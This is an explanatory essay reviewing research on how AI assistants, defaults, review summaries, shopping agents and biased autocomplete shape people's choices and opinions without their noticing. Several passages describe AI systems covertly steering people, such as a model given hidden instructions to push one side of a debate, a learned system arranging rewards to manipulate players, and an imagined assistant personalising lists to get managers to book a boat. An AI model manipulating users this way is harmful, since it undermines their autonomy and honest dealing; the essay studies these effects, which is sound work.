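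A week after booking the boat, the manager has the further difficulty of remembering where the idea came from. Psychologists call this source monitoring. According to the standard theory, which Zindulka and colleagues summarise, memories don't record their source, so people infer it from features such as the memory's sights and sounds, its setting, the feelings that came with it and any trace of the mental effort of producing it. When these clues don't identify the source, people go by how familiar the memory seems or how easily it comes to mind.

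A chatbot's suggestions lack many of the clues that help people remember where an idea came from. They answer the user's own question, appear on the same screen as the user's own words and often end up in the same document. When a colleague in the corridor suggests a boat trip, the listener can at least remember where they heard the idea.

In the experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, each idea was only a few keywords long, and when participants used the chatbot for one, the software made them paste its words in. At the memory test a week later, they saw only the finished sentences. These are the estimated chances of naming each source correctly:

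| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |

The bottom row is the manager's case, in which a person has put an AI's idea into their own words. People correctly credited the chatbot in 37.7% of these cases and claimed its idea as their own in the other 62% or so, although they had pasted it in themselves. Guessing would give 50% correct, so forgetting alone doesn't explain the result.

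Participants probably inferred the source of the idea from the sentence. More than half said they had used stylistic clues such as tone, grammar or British spelling. Someone who reads a sentence that sounds like their own will reasonably suppose that they also had the idea. Nisbett and Wilson describe this kind of plausible guess, and here it was usually wrong. The study's design encouraged it, because participants did not see the original keywords again. But people who look back at an old email or report normally see only the finished text too.

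Zindulka and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to separate memory from guesswork. It estimated that when people recognised a piece of work, they remembered the source of the idea 39% of the time and the source of the sentence 62% of the time, and otherwise guessed. Their guesses favoured themselves for ideas (57% to 43%) and the AI for sentences (60% to 40%). They seem to expect that an AI writes the words and a person has the ideas, which is the reverse of what happens when someone asks a chatbot for suggestions and then writes them up.

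Participants' confidence fell much less than their accuracy. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence was 85 when they had done everything themselves and 80 when they had written up an AI's idea. In the second case, they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

### Disliking AI and following its advice

Forgetting can't explain why people deny being influenced by AI advice they have just received. People who distrust AI readily assume that a source they dislike can't have influenced them.

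Krügel and colleagues found evidence against the theory in 2023. Moral advice from ChatGPT shifted people's judgements even when they knew it came from a chatbot, and they underestimated the shift. In 2026, Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, reported three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. Most participants preferred human advice, but AI advice moved them about as much. The news agency pressetext, in *KI-Skeptiker nicht vor deren Einfluss geschützt* (2026), called the finding a paradox in which people view AI negatively but knowingly depend on it.

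Two earlier experiments show how such a comparison works. Musso and Kappes (2023), in *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, had 138 people play 32 rounds of an investment game for real rewards, and 578 others play 26 rounds. In each round the player chose an amount to invest, received advice from an AI or a human, and then chose a final amount. The researchers calculated the weight of advice, which is how far the player moved towards it:

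(final amount − initial amount) / (advised amount − initial amount)

A weight of 0 means the player ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average in the first experiment was 0.43. At that weight, a player who meant to invest $100 and received advice to invest $200 would invest $143. The weight did not differ between AI and human advisers, although players slightly preferred humans, with an average of 57 on a scale where 50 meant indifference. The larger experiment replicated these results.

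Musso and Kappes slightly overstate their findings when they infer that preferring an adviser and using its advice are independent, since players with strong preferences did take more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred. The experiments also compare people's preferences with their behaviour, and don't test whether people know what influenced them. Players may have known that they were using advice from a source they disliked. In the larger experiment, their stated intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did, so they had some insight into what they would do. The results show that preferring human advice is a poor reason to conclude that an AI had no effect on you, but they don't prove that sceptics are unaware of AI influence.

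Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether AI or human advice moves people more. In *Man vs. Machine*, Stradi and Verdickt (2024) gave 3,600 Americans an analyst's forecast of investment returns. Participants responded less when the analyst had used AI, because they found the forecast less credible. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports a meta-analysis with a strong "human superiority effect". But in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and human advisers with a financial incentive to persuade were significantly less effective.

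Part of the disagreement may come from what each experiment varied. Stradi and Verdickt varied whether AI had contributed to a forecast, so their result mostly reflects what people think of AI. Greubel and colleagues let a chatbot and human advisers make their own case, so their result also reflects how well each argued. A chatbot could lose some influence because people distrust it but gain more because it is good at persuading. Even in Stradi and Verdickt's experiments, distrust did not eliminate the forecast's influence, since investors still revised their expectations after an AI-assisted forecast, though by less than after one made without AI.

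### Three readings of "it did not influence me"

Suppose the manager's colleague tells her about this research and asks whether the assistant influenced her, and she says no. She may not have noticed any influence, or she may have noticed it but not want to admit that a chatbot planned the outing. Or she may remember that the assistant recommended the boat, think its reasons were good, and regard the decision as her own. In that last case, she is using "influence" to mean something improper, like pressure or a trick, so she isn't denying that the assistant made a difference.

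Researchers face the same ambiguity when users of biased writing tools deny being swayed, or when analysts explain choices they made with an AI agent. An experiment could resolve it, at least for a group, but a yes-or-no question about influence can't.

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers randomly divide 2,000 office managers into two equal groups. The assistant lists the boat first and gives reasons for it in one group, and does the same for the museum in the other. In the first group 600 managers book the boat, compared with 300 in the second. So at least 300 of the 600 would not have booked the boat if the assistant had favoured the museum. If only 50 of the 600 say the assistant influenced them, at least 250 were influenced but don't say so.

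The researchers could test whether the managers are hiding what they noticed by giving some of them more reason to answer honestly. Immediately after the booking, they would ask a randomly chosen half, privately and anonymously, which outing the assistant favoured, and pay them for correct answers. They would ask the other half face to face, without payment. If many more people name the favoured outing in private, the others were keeping quiet out of embarrassment or indifference. If hardly anyone can name it even for money, they probably never noticed that the assistant favoured one.

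A manager can notice that the assistant favoured the boat without noticing that this made a difference. So the researchers should also ask what each manager would have booked if the assistant had recommended the museum. Individual answers can't be checked, but the total can be compared with the experiment. Whatever the managers say about "influence", they have a fair idea as a group of how far the assistant moved them if 280 of the 600 say they would have booked the museum, but not if only 20 do.

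Testing whether the reasons influenced the choice requires two more groups of managers. One sees the boat at the top of the list without any reasons. The other sees the reasons for both outings side by side, in random order, with neither outing recommended. If managers choose the boat just as often when it tops the list without reasons, the reasons probably didn't sway the original group, even if its members sincerely cite them. If the boat loses its advantage without reasons but is chosen often in the side-by-side comparison, managers who say good reasons persuaded them have a much stronger case.

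Participants could still misjudge how good the chatbot's reasons were. Greubel and colleagues designed one fund to be worse than the other, so nobody had a sound financial reason to choose it, and a participant who found the chatbot's case for it convincing was persuaded by a bad argument.

An easier test would be to tell the managers about the lean and let them choose again. If they stick with the boat, that doesn't necessarily mean they endorse the reasons for it, because the boat is already their choice, and people defend a choice they think is theirs even when somebody else has swapped it for the one they made.

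## Defaults, order and placement

If the assistant's booking form has the boat ticked by default, the manager is more likely to book a boat, even though the tick gives her no new information about boats. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why defaults have this effect.

People tend to keep a default for three reasons. The first is ease, because leaving the tick alone takes no effort, while changing it takes a click and some thought about museums. The second is endorsement, because people read the default as a recommendation. The manager may assume that whoever designed the form thinks boats suit most offices. The third is endowment. Once "boat" is ticked, the boat feels like something she already has, and switching to the museum means giving it up. People tend to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size,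 so the museum has to be clearly better for her to switch.

### A retirement plan that people had to leave

Until April 1998, employees of a large American health care and insurance company had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join its retirement savings plan. After that, the company enrolled new employees automatically, putting 3% of their pay into a low-risk fund unless they declined. They could change the rate or the fund at any time. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) found that 86% of employees hired in the year after the change were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before.

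The effect was larger than these figures suggest, because the earlier employees had had an extra year to sign up. When they had been at the company only as long as the new employees, just 37% of them were in the plan.

The two groups were not randomly assigned, but they were similar in most respects. When the company introduced automatic enrolment, it also abolished a one-year waiting period, which could have raised participation by itself. Madrian and Shea checked this by comparing two groups of employees who had joined before automatic enrolment, only one of which had benefited from the shorter wait. After the same length of service, 48.7% and 49.4% were in the plan, so the waiting period seems to have made little difference.

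If automatic enrolment explains the whole rise in participation from 37% to 86%, at least 57% of the new participants would not have been in the plan without it. That figure comes from the formula for the minimum probability of causation, (0.86 − 0.37) / 0.86. The effect was greatest among those least likely to sign up for themselves. In the lowest pay group, participation rose from 13% when employees had to opt in to 80% when they had to opt out. In the highest pay group, it rose from 68% to 95%.

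The default also affected people who would have joined anyway. Of the automatically enrolled participants, 76% were saving exactly 3% of their pay, a rate that only about 10% of earlier participants had chosen. The most popular choice had been 6%. Many of the 76% would otherwise have saved nothing, but not all of them. Madrian and Shea calculated that if everyone whom the default brought into the plan had stayed at 3%, 52.9% of all new employees would have been at that rate. The actual figure was 65.1%. The additional 12.2% of new employees would apparently have joined by themselves and chosen a different rate, probably a higher one.

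Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice from the company. But 3% was simply a common default among employers, and the fund was a conservative one that few employees had chosen for themselves.

### How strong defaults are

Few defaults have had as large an effect as this one. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results, covering 73,675 people, that compared opting in with opting out. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who chose it by an average of 27 percentage points. But the results varied widely. The default had a significant effect in the expected direction in 46 of the 58 sets and no significant effect in ten. In the other two, it made people less likely to choose the option.

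Defaults worked better for consumer purchases than for other decisions, and less well for environmental ones. Two trained coders read each study and rated how much its default was likely to involve each of the three mechanisms. Defaults that involved more endorsement or endowment had larger effects, while ease made no detectable difference. However, the test was weak, because the ratings were educated guesses and the studies hardly varied how difficult it was to opt out. That difficulty varies a lot in real life. Chile, for instance, once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box and later required a notarised statement.

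A more serious problem for research on nudges in general is that journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which makes the average published effect too large. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined 447 results on nudges of all kinds and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (2022). They averaged over several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that fitted the data better. A small study needs a large effect to reach statistical significance, so if small studies report larger effects than big ones, the small studies that found little have probably gone unpublished.

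| Type of nudge | Average effect before correction | After correction | After correction, most precise result per study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Structure, which includes defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Information | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Assistance | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, an effect of 0.43 raises the share choosing the nudged option by about 21 percentage points, and an effect of 0.04 raises it by about 2. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, the corrected estimate of 0.12 is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The evidence on these nudges was evenly balanced between some effect and none, but it favoured an effect by about three to one when Maier and colleagues used only the most precise result from each study. Their title is therefore a little too strong for defaults,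 although it fairly describes the evidence on nudges that only provide information.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) objects that an average near zero can hide real effects. In the data, 91% of the results are positive. The correction models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies that a great many negative results went unpublished. That may be true, but the published results would look much the same if most nudges did very little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired.

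That is a good reason not to conclude that nudges never work, and Maier and colleagues themselves say that some might. Replication Index's alternative figure is less convincing. It is an average effect of 0.26, calculated from only the positive half of the bell curve in Maier and colleagues' correction. But the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero always has a positive average, even if the nudges backfire as often as they work. A policymaker choosing a nudge doesn't know which half it will come from. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, goes further, arguing that averages over such different interventions are meaningless.

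Government trials avoid much of the problem of publication bias, because researchers can obtain the full record. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, DellaVigna and Linos compared nudges in academic journals with 126 trials, involving 23 million people, run by two government-linked "nudge units". Take-up rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

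Defaults probably have a larger effect than that. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58, but this comes from only 14 results and has a plausible range of 0.17 to 1.00. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their estimate, but they warn that their test is unreliable when results vary so much. Defaults can have very large effects, as they did on retirement saving, but the average is a poor guide to any particular default's effect.

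In four experiments, White (2021, *The Limits of Defaults*) found that defaults helped most when people had to decide quickly. The advantage was trivial or absent when people had more time. Many people use an AI assistant because they are short of time.

### Why people don't see them

An employee who saves 3% by default has no decision to remember, because the question of saving 6% instead never came up. If somebody asks why she is in the plan, she can say that it's sensible to save for retirement. That was equally true for the colleague who started a year earlier and isn't in the plan. Like the shoppers who said they chose stockings for their quality, she can give a good reason, and the design of a form hardly seems like a reason.

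The three mechanisms are hard to notice in different ways. People don't notice effort they never had to make. If the employee takes the default as advice, she may remember thinking that the company must have looked into it, but she will regard that as her own judgement about whom to trust. If she sees her present take-home pay as normal, saving 6% will look like a pay cut, and she will experience this as a dislike of saving more, not as a result of her starting point. She also sees only one version of the form, so she can't tell what she would have done with the other.

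People may not believe in the effect either. Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2017), in *Default neglect in attempts at social influence*, asked managers, students and other adults to get another person to choose a particular option. They could only do this by choosing which option to present as the default. Across 11 samples with 2,844 participants, 50.8% made the desired option the default, about what chance would produce. Practice and feedback didn't help. The researchers call this failure to see or use the power of defaults when trying to influence others "default neglect". However, 90.1% of the members of a society of decision researchers who answered a survey had predicted that people would use the default, according to Stanford GSB's *The Power of Doing Nothing* (2018).

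Participants understood some of the reasons defaults work. When asked about laziness, they correctly said that lazy people would be more likely to stick with a default. But when asked only about defaults, they didn't apply this knowledge, and most did not expect defaults to have any effect on average.

Psychologists in San Diego suspected that the task had confused people. In one version, participants played a chief executive who wanted a new employee to take the better-paid of two jobs, or the one with more holiday. Participants who made the better-paid job the default also had to present the advantages and drawbacks of switching to the other one. To advertise the higher pay, they would have had to make the other job the default, which worked against their goal. With the original materials, 38.6% of participants chose the default that served their goal, which is worse than chance. With a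 simpler version that separated choosing the default from presenting the advantages and drawbacks, 61.5% did.

People did better still in everyday situations. The psychologists asked 146 students to imagine arranging lunch with a friend and choose between two text messages. Each message proposed one restaurant and invited the friend to object if they preferred the other. In 87.7% of cases, the students chose the message that proposed the restaurant they were supposed to want.

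So people can use defaults when the situation is simple, and the 50.8% reflects the game more than it reflects people in general. But a student who proposes her favourite restaurant may just be saying what she wants, without knowing that her friend would have accepted the other one just as readily. People who know how to set a default may also fail to notice one that somebody else has set, or think that defaults don't work on them.

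### When people know about the default

Defaults can influence people who have been told about them, which suggests that they don't work only because people overlook them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that records which medical treatments a person would want if they became too ill to say. The form had default answers, and the researchers told people about them either before they filled in the form or afterwards, when they could still change their answers. The defaults continued to influence what people chose.

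Bruns and colleagues obtained a similar result with money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In their laboratory experiment, a default amount increased people's contributions to reducing carbon emissions. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. None of these explanations significantly reduced the effect. A small reduction is still possible, but a warning clearly didn't cancel the default's effect. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review from 2026, reaches the same conclusion about nudges generally and adds that they work better when people already wanted the option.

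The three mechanisms help to explain why. Telling people about a default doesn't make it easier to change or alter the point from which they judge the alternatives. It may even strengthen the implied endorsement. An employee who learns that the company chose 3% on purpose has more reason to treat it as advice, unless she distrusts the company. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever set them.

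Recognition (noticing an influence) is therefore different from resistance (not being moved by it). The manager could notice that the assistant has ticked the boat option, realise that this makes her more likely to book it, and book it anyway because she has a meeting in two minutes.

### What comes first

Online shops increasingly put an AI-written summary of customer reviews above the reviews themselves, and *First Impressions* tested the effect of this placement. In an online experiment, 278 American participants imagined buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a baby's changing table and garbage bags. They read each product's description and rated how they felt about the product and how likely they were to buy it, on five-point scales. Then they saw either an AI summary or four user reviews, rated the product again, saw the other, and rated it a third time.

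The researchers edited real summaries from Amazon to make a positive and a negative version of each. In the positive summary of the camera, for instance, customers praised its picture quality, and in the negative one they complained about it. Participants saw every combination of good and bad summaries with good and bad reviews.

A summary moved people's feelings about the product in its own direction by about 0.9 of a point when it came before the reviews, but by only about 0.4 when it came after them. The reviews had much the same influence in either position. They could overturn an impression created by a summary, but a summary did little to overturn one created by reviews. Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones, particularly when they came first.

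Participants ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6% of cases, although it had moved their ratings further in about 27–28%. They gave the summary too much credit in only about 5%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the paper's percentages don't fit together perfectly, so the two-to-one ratio is approximate. Participants did have some awareness of what had influenced them, since they tended to give a better rank to a source that had moved their ratings more, but the relationship was weak.

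The order of the sources may explain part of the mismatch. Suppose the summary and the reviews both say that the camera is excellent. Whichever comes first will raise the rating, leaving the other little to add. The first source then appears stronger, even if the other alone would have produced the same rating. A participant who saw the summary first but ranks the reviews higher isn't necessarily wrong, because the question was which source had helped, and reviews can help by confirming the summary. Each source's influence is clearer when the two disagree, and in those cases participants moved further towards the reviews.

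The experiment made everybody look at both the summary and the reviews, so it shows how well reviews can correct a summary when people read them. Outside the experiment, many shoppers may never reach the reviews, for example because they close the page after reading a negative summary.

### Arrangements that learn

Employers, shops and governments were using defaults and prominent placement long before they had AI. But a printed form is the same for everyone, and its designer has to guess what will work. Software can show each person a different arrangement, record what they do and adjust the next one accordingly. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, called this a "hypernudge" in 2017. She argued that nudges based on large amounts of data are unusually powerful because they are networked, pervasive and continuously updated.

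The dispute about averages matters to a policymaker who can introduce only one nudge and needs to know whether nudges usually work. It matters less to a shop that can test a hundred arrangements, because the shop needs only a few that work and can drop the others. According to the rule of thumb for sample sizes, detecting an effect of 27 percentage points takes about 55 people in each of two groups, so a shop with 100,000 customers could run a separate test on each of some 900 types of customer. If a default attracts hurried customers and annoys careful ones, the shop can use it only on the hurried ones.

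Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020) that a machine can learn such arrangements by itself. They recorded people making choices in simple games and trained a neural network to imitate them. A second system then learned through trial and error to steer the imitation towards a target by adjusting what the imitation encountered. Finally, they tried the second system on real people.

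In one game, players repeatedly chose between two boxes, either of which might contain a reward. Before each turn, a system decided which boxes would contain a reward, aiming to steer players towards one particular box. It had to place the same number of rewards in both boxes, but it could choose when to place them. It could put rewards in the target box when players were likely to open it, and use up the other box's rewards on turns when they probably wouldn't look there. Players chose the target box about 70% of the time.

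In another game, players had to press a button for one symbol but not for another. The system arranged the symbols in an order that increased players' mistakes by almost 25%. In a third game, players invested money with the system, which decided how much to pay back. It learned either to keep as much as possible for itself or to even out the earnings, depending on the goal researchers gave it.

These were artificial games with quick feedback, and they don't show that any company steers its customers this way. But the game with the boxes does show how hard such steering would be to detect. A player who concluded that one box was luckier would be reporting their experience accurately, because that box had rewarded them more often. To detect the steering, they would have needed to know about the rewards in the boxes they hadn't opened.

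Personalised arrangements also make it harder for people to notice influence by comparing their choices. If everyone gets the same form, two colleagues can discover that they both saved 3% and ask why. But suppose an assistant has learned that one office manager takes the first suggestion on a busy morning and another always picks the second-cheapest. It can get both to book the boat by putting it first on one list and making it the second-cheapest option on the other. If the managers compared lists, they would find only the boat in common, and might take their agreement as a sign that it was a good idea.

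### When a software agent does the choosing

People can also let an AI agent visit the website and make the whole choice for them. In the experiments so far, agents have followed defaults most of the time, even though they don't get tired or rushed.

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop. The agents were based on six language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each had to buy six products for a meal with friends, choosing between two versions of each. In one condition, the shop had already selected one of the two versions. In another, a label described one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The researchers varied which version was preselected or labelled, so an agent that ignored the preselection or label would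 choose the favoured version half the time.

Agents kept the preselected product in 92% of choices without step-by-step reasoning and in 86% with a high level of it. But the customer satisfaction label raised the favoured product's share to 96% without reasoning and 98% with it. Agents that reason more may give the label more weight because a claim about customer satisfaction looks like a relevant fact.

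In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on decision models, which are faster and cheaper AI systems that pick from a set of options without writing text. Three such models took the preselected product in 97.5% to 99.9% of choices, compared with 47% to 49% when the shop favoured neither product. The customer satisfaction label had less effect on them, raising the share to between 75% and 96%. Buying all six items took about six seconds and cost roughly a tenth of a cent.

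The products in these tests were ordinary groceries such as milk and pasta, and in the language-model experiment the agent had instructions to pick whichever it preferred. An agent with no reason to prefer a particular carton of milk does no harm by keeping the one already in the basket. If its user had asked for the cheapest milk or for organic milk, it might have ignored the default far more often. The results are most relevant to errands for which people give few instructions, but those are also the errands people are most likely to delegate without checking.

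The owner of such an agent sees a receipt for milk and pasta. It doesn't show that the shop had preselected them, so the owner may reasonably assume that the agent compared the alternatives. People who shop online themselves at least see the page where the items are ticked, even if they don't think about it.

Looking at the page afterwards might not help much either. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) studied more than six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace for independent sellers. They measured how well a language model could predict from a listing's text whether an AI system would select the product. By this measure, listings became more informative after the release of ChatGPT, with a rise of over 40% of the maximum possible. Sellers may have done this deliberately or copied listings that sold well. When Frey and Ethayarajh tested the listings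 on people, they found little or no change in how useful people found the text. An owner who reads the listing to find out why the agent bought something may therefore see an ordinary product description.

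## Suggestions that arrive while a person is writing

Autocomplete, the feature of email programs and word processors that proposes the next few words, produces new defaults as a person writes, unlike a form whose boxes are ticked before anybody opens it. If the office manager begins her invitation with "This summer we are" and stops to think, the words "going on a boat trip" appear in grey at the cursor after a second or two. She can press the tab key to add them to her email or keep typing to make them disappear.

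Later work on such suggestions builds on an experiment by Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for a mock online discussion about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which suggested continuations whenever they paused. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for society when assisting half of these writers, and that it is bad when assisting the other half. They had to repeat the instruction just before each writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model's suggestions tended to agree with writers who strongly opposed the assigned view.

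Independent judges then labelled the opinion in each sentence. People who wrote alone argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Those with the positive assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and those with the critical assistant about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who used the positive assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction.

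Laziness explains only part of this. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The assistant's effect was largest on posts by people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large for those who spent four to six minutes.

### Judging ideas instead of forming them

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) tried to find out what happens during the pauses. They had 19 people write with the same kind of assistant, then played each session back to them, stopping where suggestions had appeared to ask what they had been thinking. People's accounts of their own thoughts can be wrong, but the interviewers asked straight after the session and showed people what they had seen at the time, as Newell and Shanks recommend.

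Participants started by searching their memory for something to say, as people normally do when they write, but a suggestion often arrived before they had finished. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one said. "I'm reading the sentence." They were deciding whether they agreed with the suggested sentence instead of working out what they thought, and several found this easier.

People can agree with far more sentences than they would think of writing. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". That was a fair way to judge each suggestion, but the essay still moved away from what the writer had planned, because the writer was choosing from the ideas the assistant happened to present.

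Participants often personalised the suggestions they accepted. One accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, then felt a need to explain it and added a personal experience. Someone who rereads such a paragraph will recognise the experience and may well assume the claim it supports was theirs too. In the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, people made this kind of mistake about most of the AI ideas they had written up themselves.

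Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote. One participant, who found the assistant far too positive about social media, began arguing against its points and so wrote about the subjects it had raised.

Most participants felt in control throughout because they could delete or change anything. One denied that the assistant had influenced them, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". This freedom to reject suggestions is a good reason to think that participants controlled which ones went into the text, but they could not reject the assistant's influence on which ideas came to mind, and they never found out what they would have thought of in a longer pause. Two participants eventually trusted the assistant enough to press tab without reading the whole sentence. Three others found the assistant a constant nuisance, including a trained writer who typed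 fast to keep suggestions from appearing.

### Effects on what people write about

Bhat and colleagues also analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner, which suggests that reading suggestions took up much of the time they saved. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds per essay. If the same software had responded to the pauses of people who wrote without an assistant, it would have shown suggestions for only 72 seconds.

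The researchers then sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics, such as loneliness or staying in touch with family. When a writer had seen at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the essay mentioned it were 3.97 times as high. If 20% of writers would otherwise mention a topic, about 50% would mention it after seeing such a suggestion. Much of this increase came from suggested text that writers accepted. But when the researchers counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

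Some of this correlation probably reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions. Autocomplete continues whatever is on the page, so a writer who has started on loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues accept that their analysis is not strictly causal. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and writers with the positive assistant devoted more to global connections. The assistants must have caused those differences, although the differences include text that writers accepted word for word.

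### From the essay to the opinion

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments, with 2,582 people, that extended the question to more contentious subjects. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments first, then wrote without autocomplete.

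Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), in a survey that included unrelated questions to disguise the study's purpose. People who had used the biased autocomplete were nearly half a point closer to its position than people who had written alone. A difference of that size would result if nearly half of them had moved one step along the scale, such as from 3 (not sure) to 4.

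The list of arguments had less effect than the autocomplete suggestions, so new information can't be the whole explanation. But people read the list once, before they needed it, whereas the suggestions appeared repeatedly, fitted the sentence in progress and could be added to the essay with one keystroke. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. They were not a random group, so they might have differed from the others to begin with. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, those who accepted none probably started further from the assistant's position than average. That makes it harder to attribute their ending up closer to it than the people who wrote alone to initial differences.

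In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks in advance. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because the US Constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. Again, people who used the assistant moved towards its position, while the views of those who wrote alone didn't change.

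Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or arguments. These denials are hard to interpret because people mean different things by "influence".

In the 2023 experiment, only 10% of the people who agreed with the assistant noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Yet those who disagreed were less likely to say that the assistant had affected their argument (about 20%, against 34% of those who agreed).

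Jakesch and colleagues conclude that participants were often unaware of the influence. That is plausible for the essays, which the assistants changed a great deal, but less clear for opinions. The positive assistant raised the share of people who called social media good by 10 percentage points, which implies that it changed at least 10% of the answers. More than 10% of people admitted to some influence, but nobody can tell whether they were the people whose answers it changed.

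At the end of the 2023 experiment, participants were also asked what they had thought about social media before they took part. Those answers also leaned towards the assistant's position, by 14% of a standard deviation. This helps to explain why people might not notice a change of mind. If their memory of their old opinion shifts towards the new one, they will see less difference between the two.

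### Consistency with what one has just written

Participants took all these surveys soon after writing. Someone who has just argued that standardised tests are fair may say so again a few minutes later simply to be consistent. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify the mechanism, and suggested three possibilities. People may adjust the opinion they report to fit what they wrote, they may infer their opinion from what they wrote, or the arguments they have just used may come to mind more easily.

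The results fit an explanation of this kind. People who only read the list of arguments also wrote an essay, but they had more freedom to leave the arguments out, and their opinions moved less. Even those who accepted no suggestions may have written a different essay because of them, as Bhat and colleagues' interviews suggest. Jakesch and colleagues add that the assistant affected people's posts from the first sentence onwards. If people had been persuaded by good arguments, the effect should have grown as they wrote.

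A wish to please the researchers is a less likely explanation. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

Even if consistency is the whole explanation, the AI still influenced these people, because without it they would have written something else and been consistent with that. But the influence might wear off within the hour. Nobody has measured how long it lasts, or whether it builds up in people who use autocomplete every day. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* reports an experiment without AI in which people became more favourable to a proposal after writing an essay about it, by 0.55 standard deviations. A week later, they were still 0.50 above where they had started. So changes in opinion caused by writing can outlast the session, at least when people have deliberately argued for one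 side. The initial shift in the 2023 experiment was much smaller, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

### Warnings before and after

Because so few people in the first experiment had noticed the bias, Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing it out would protect people. In the second experiment, they warned some people before the writing task that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less than those of people who weren't warned. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. With about 1,100 people spread over several groups, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the warnings clearly didn't solve the problem.

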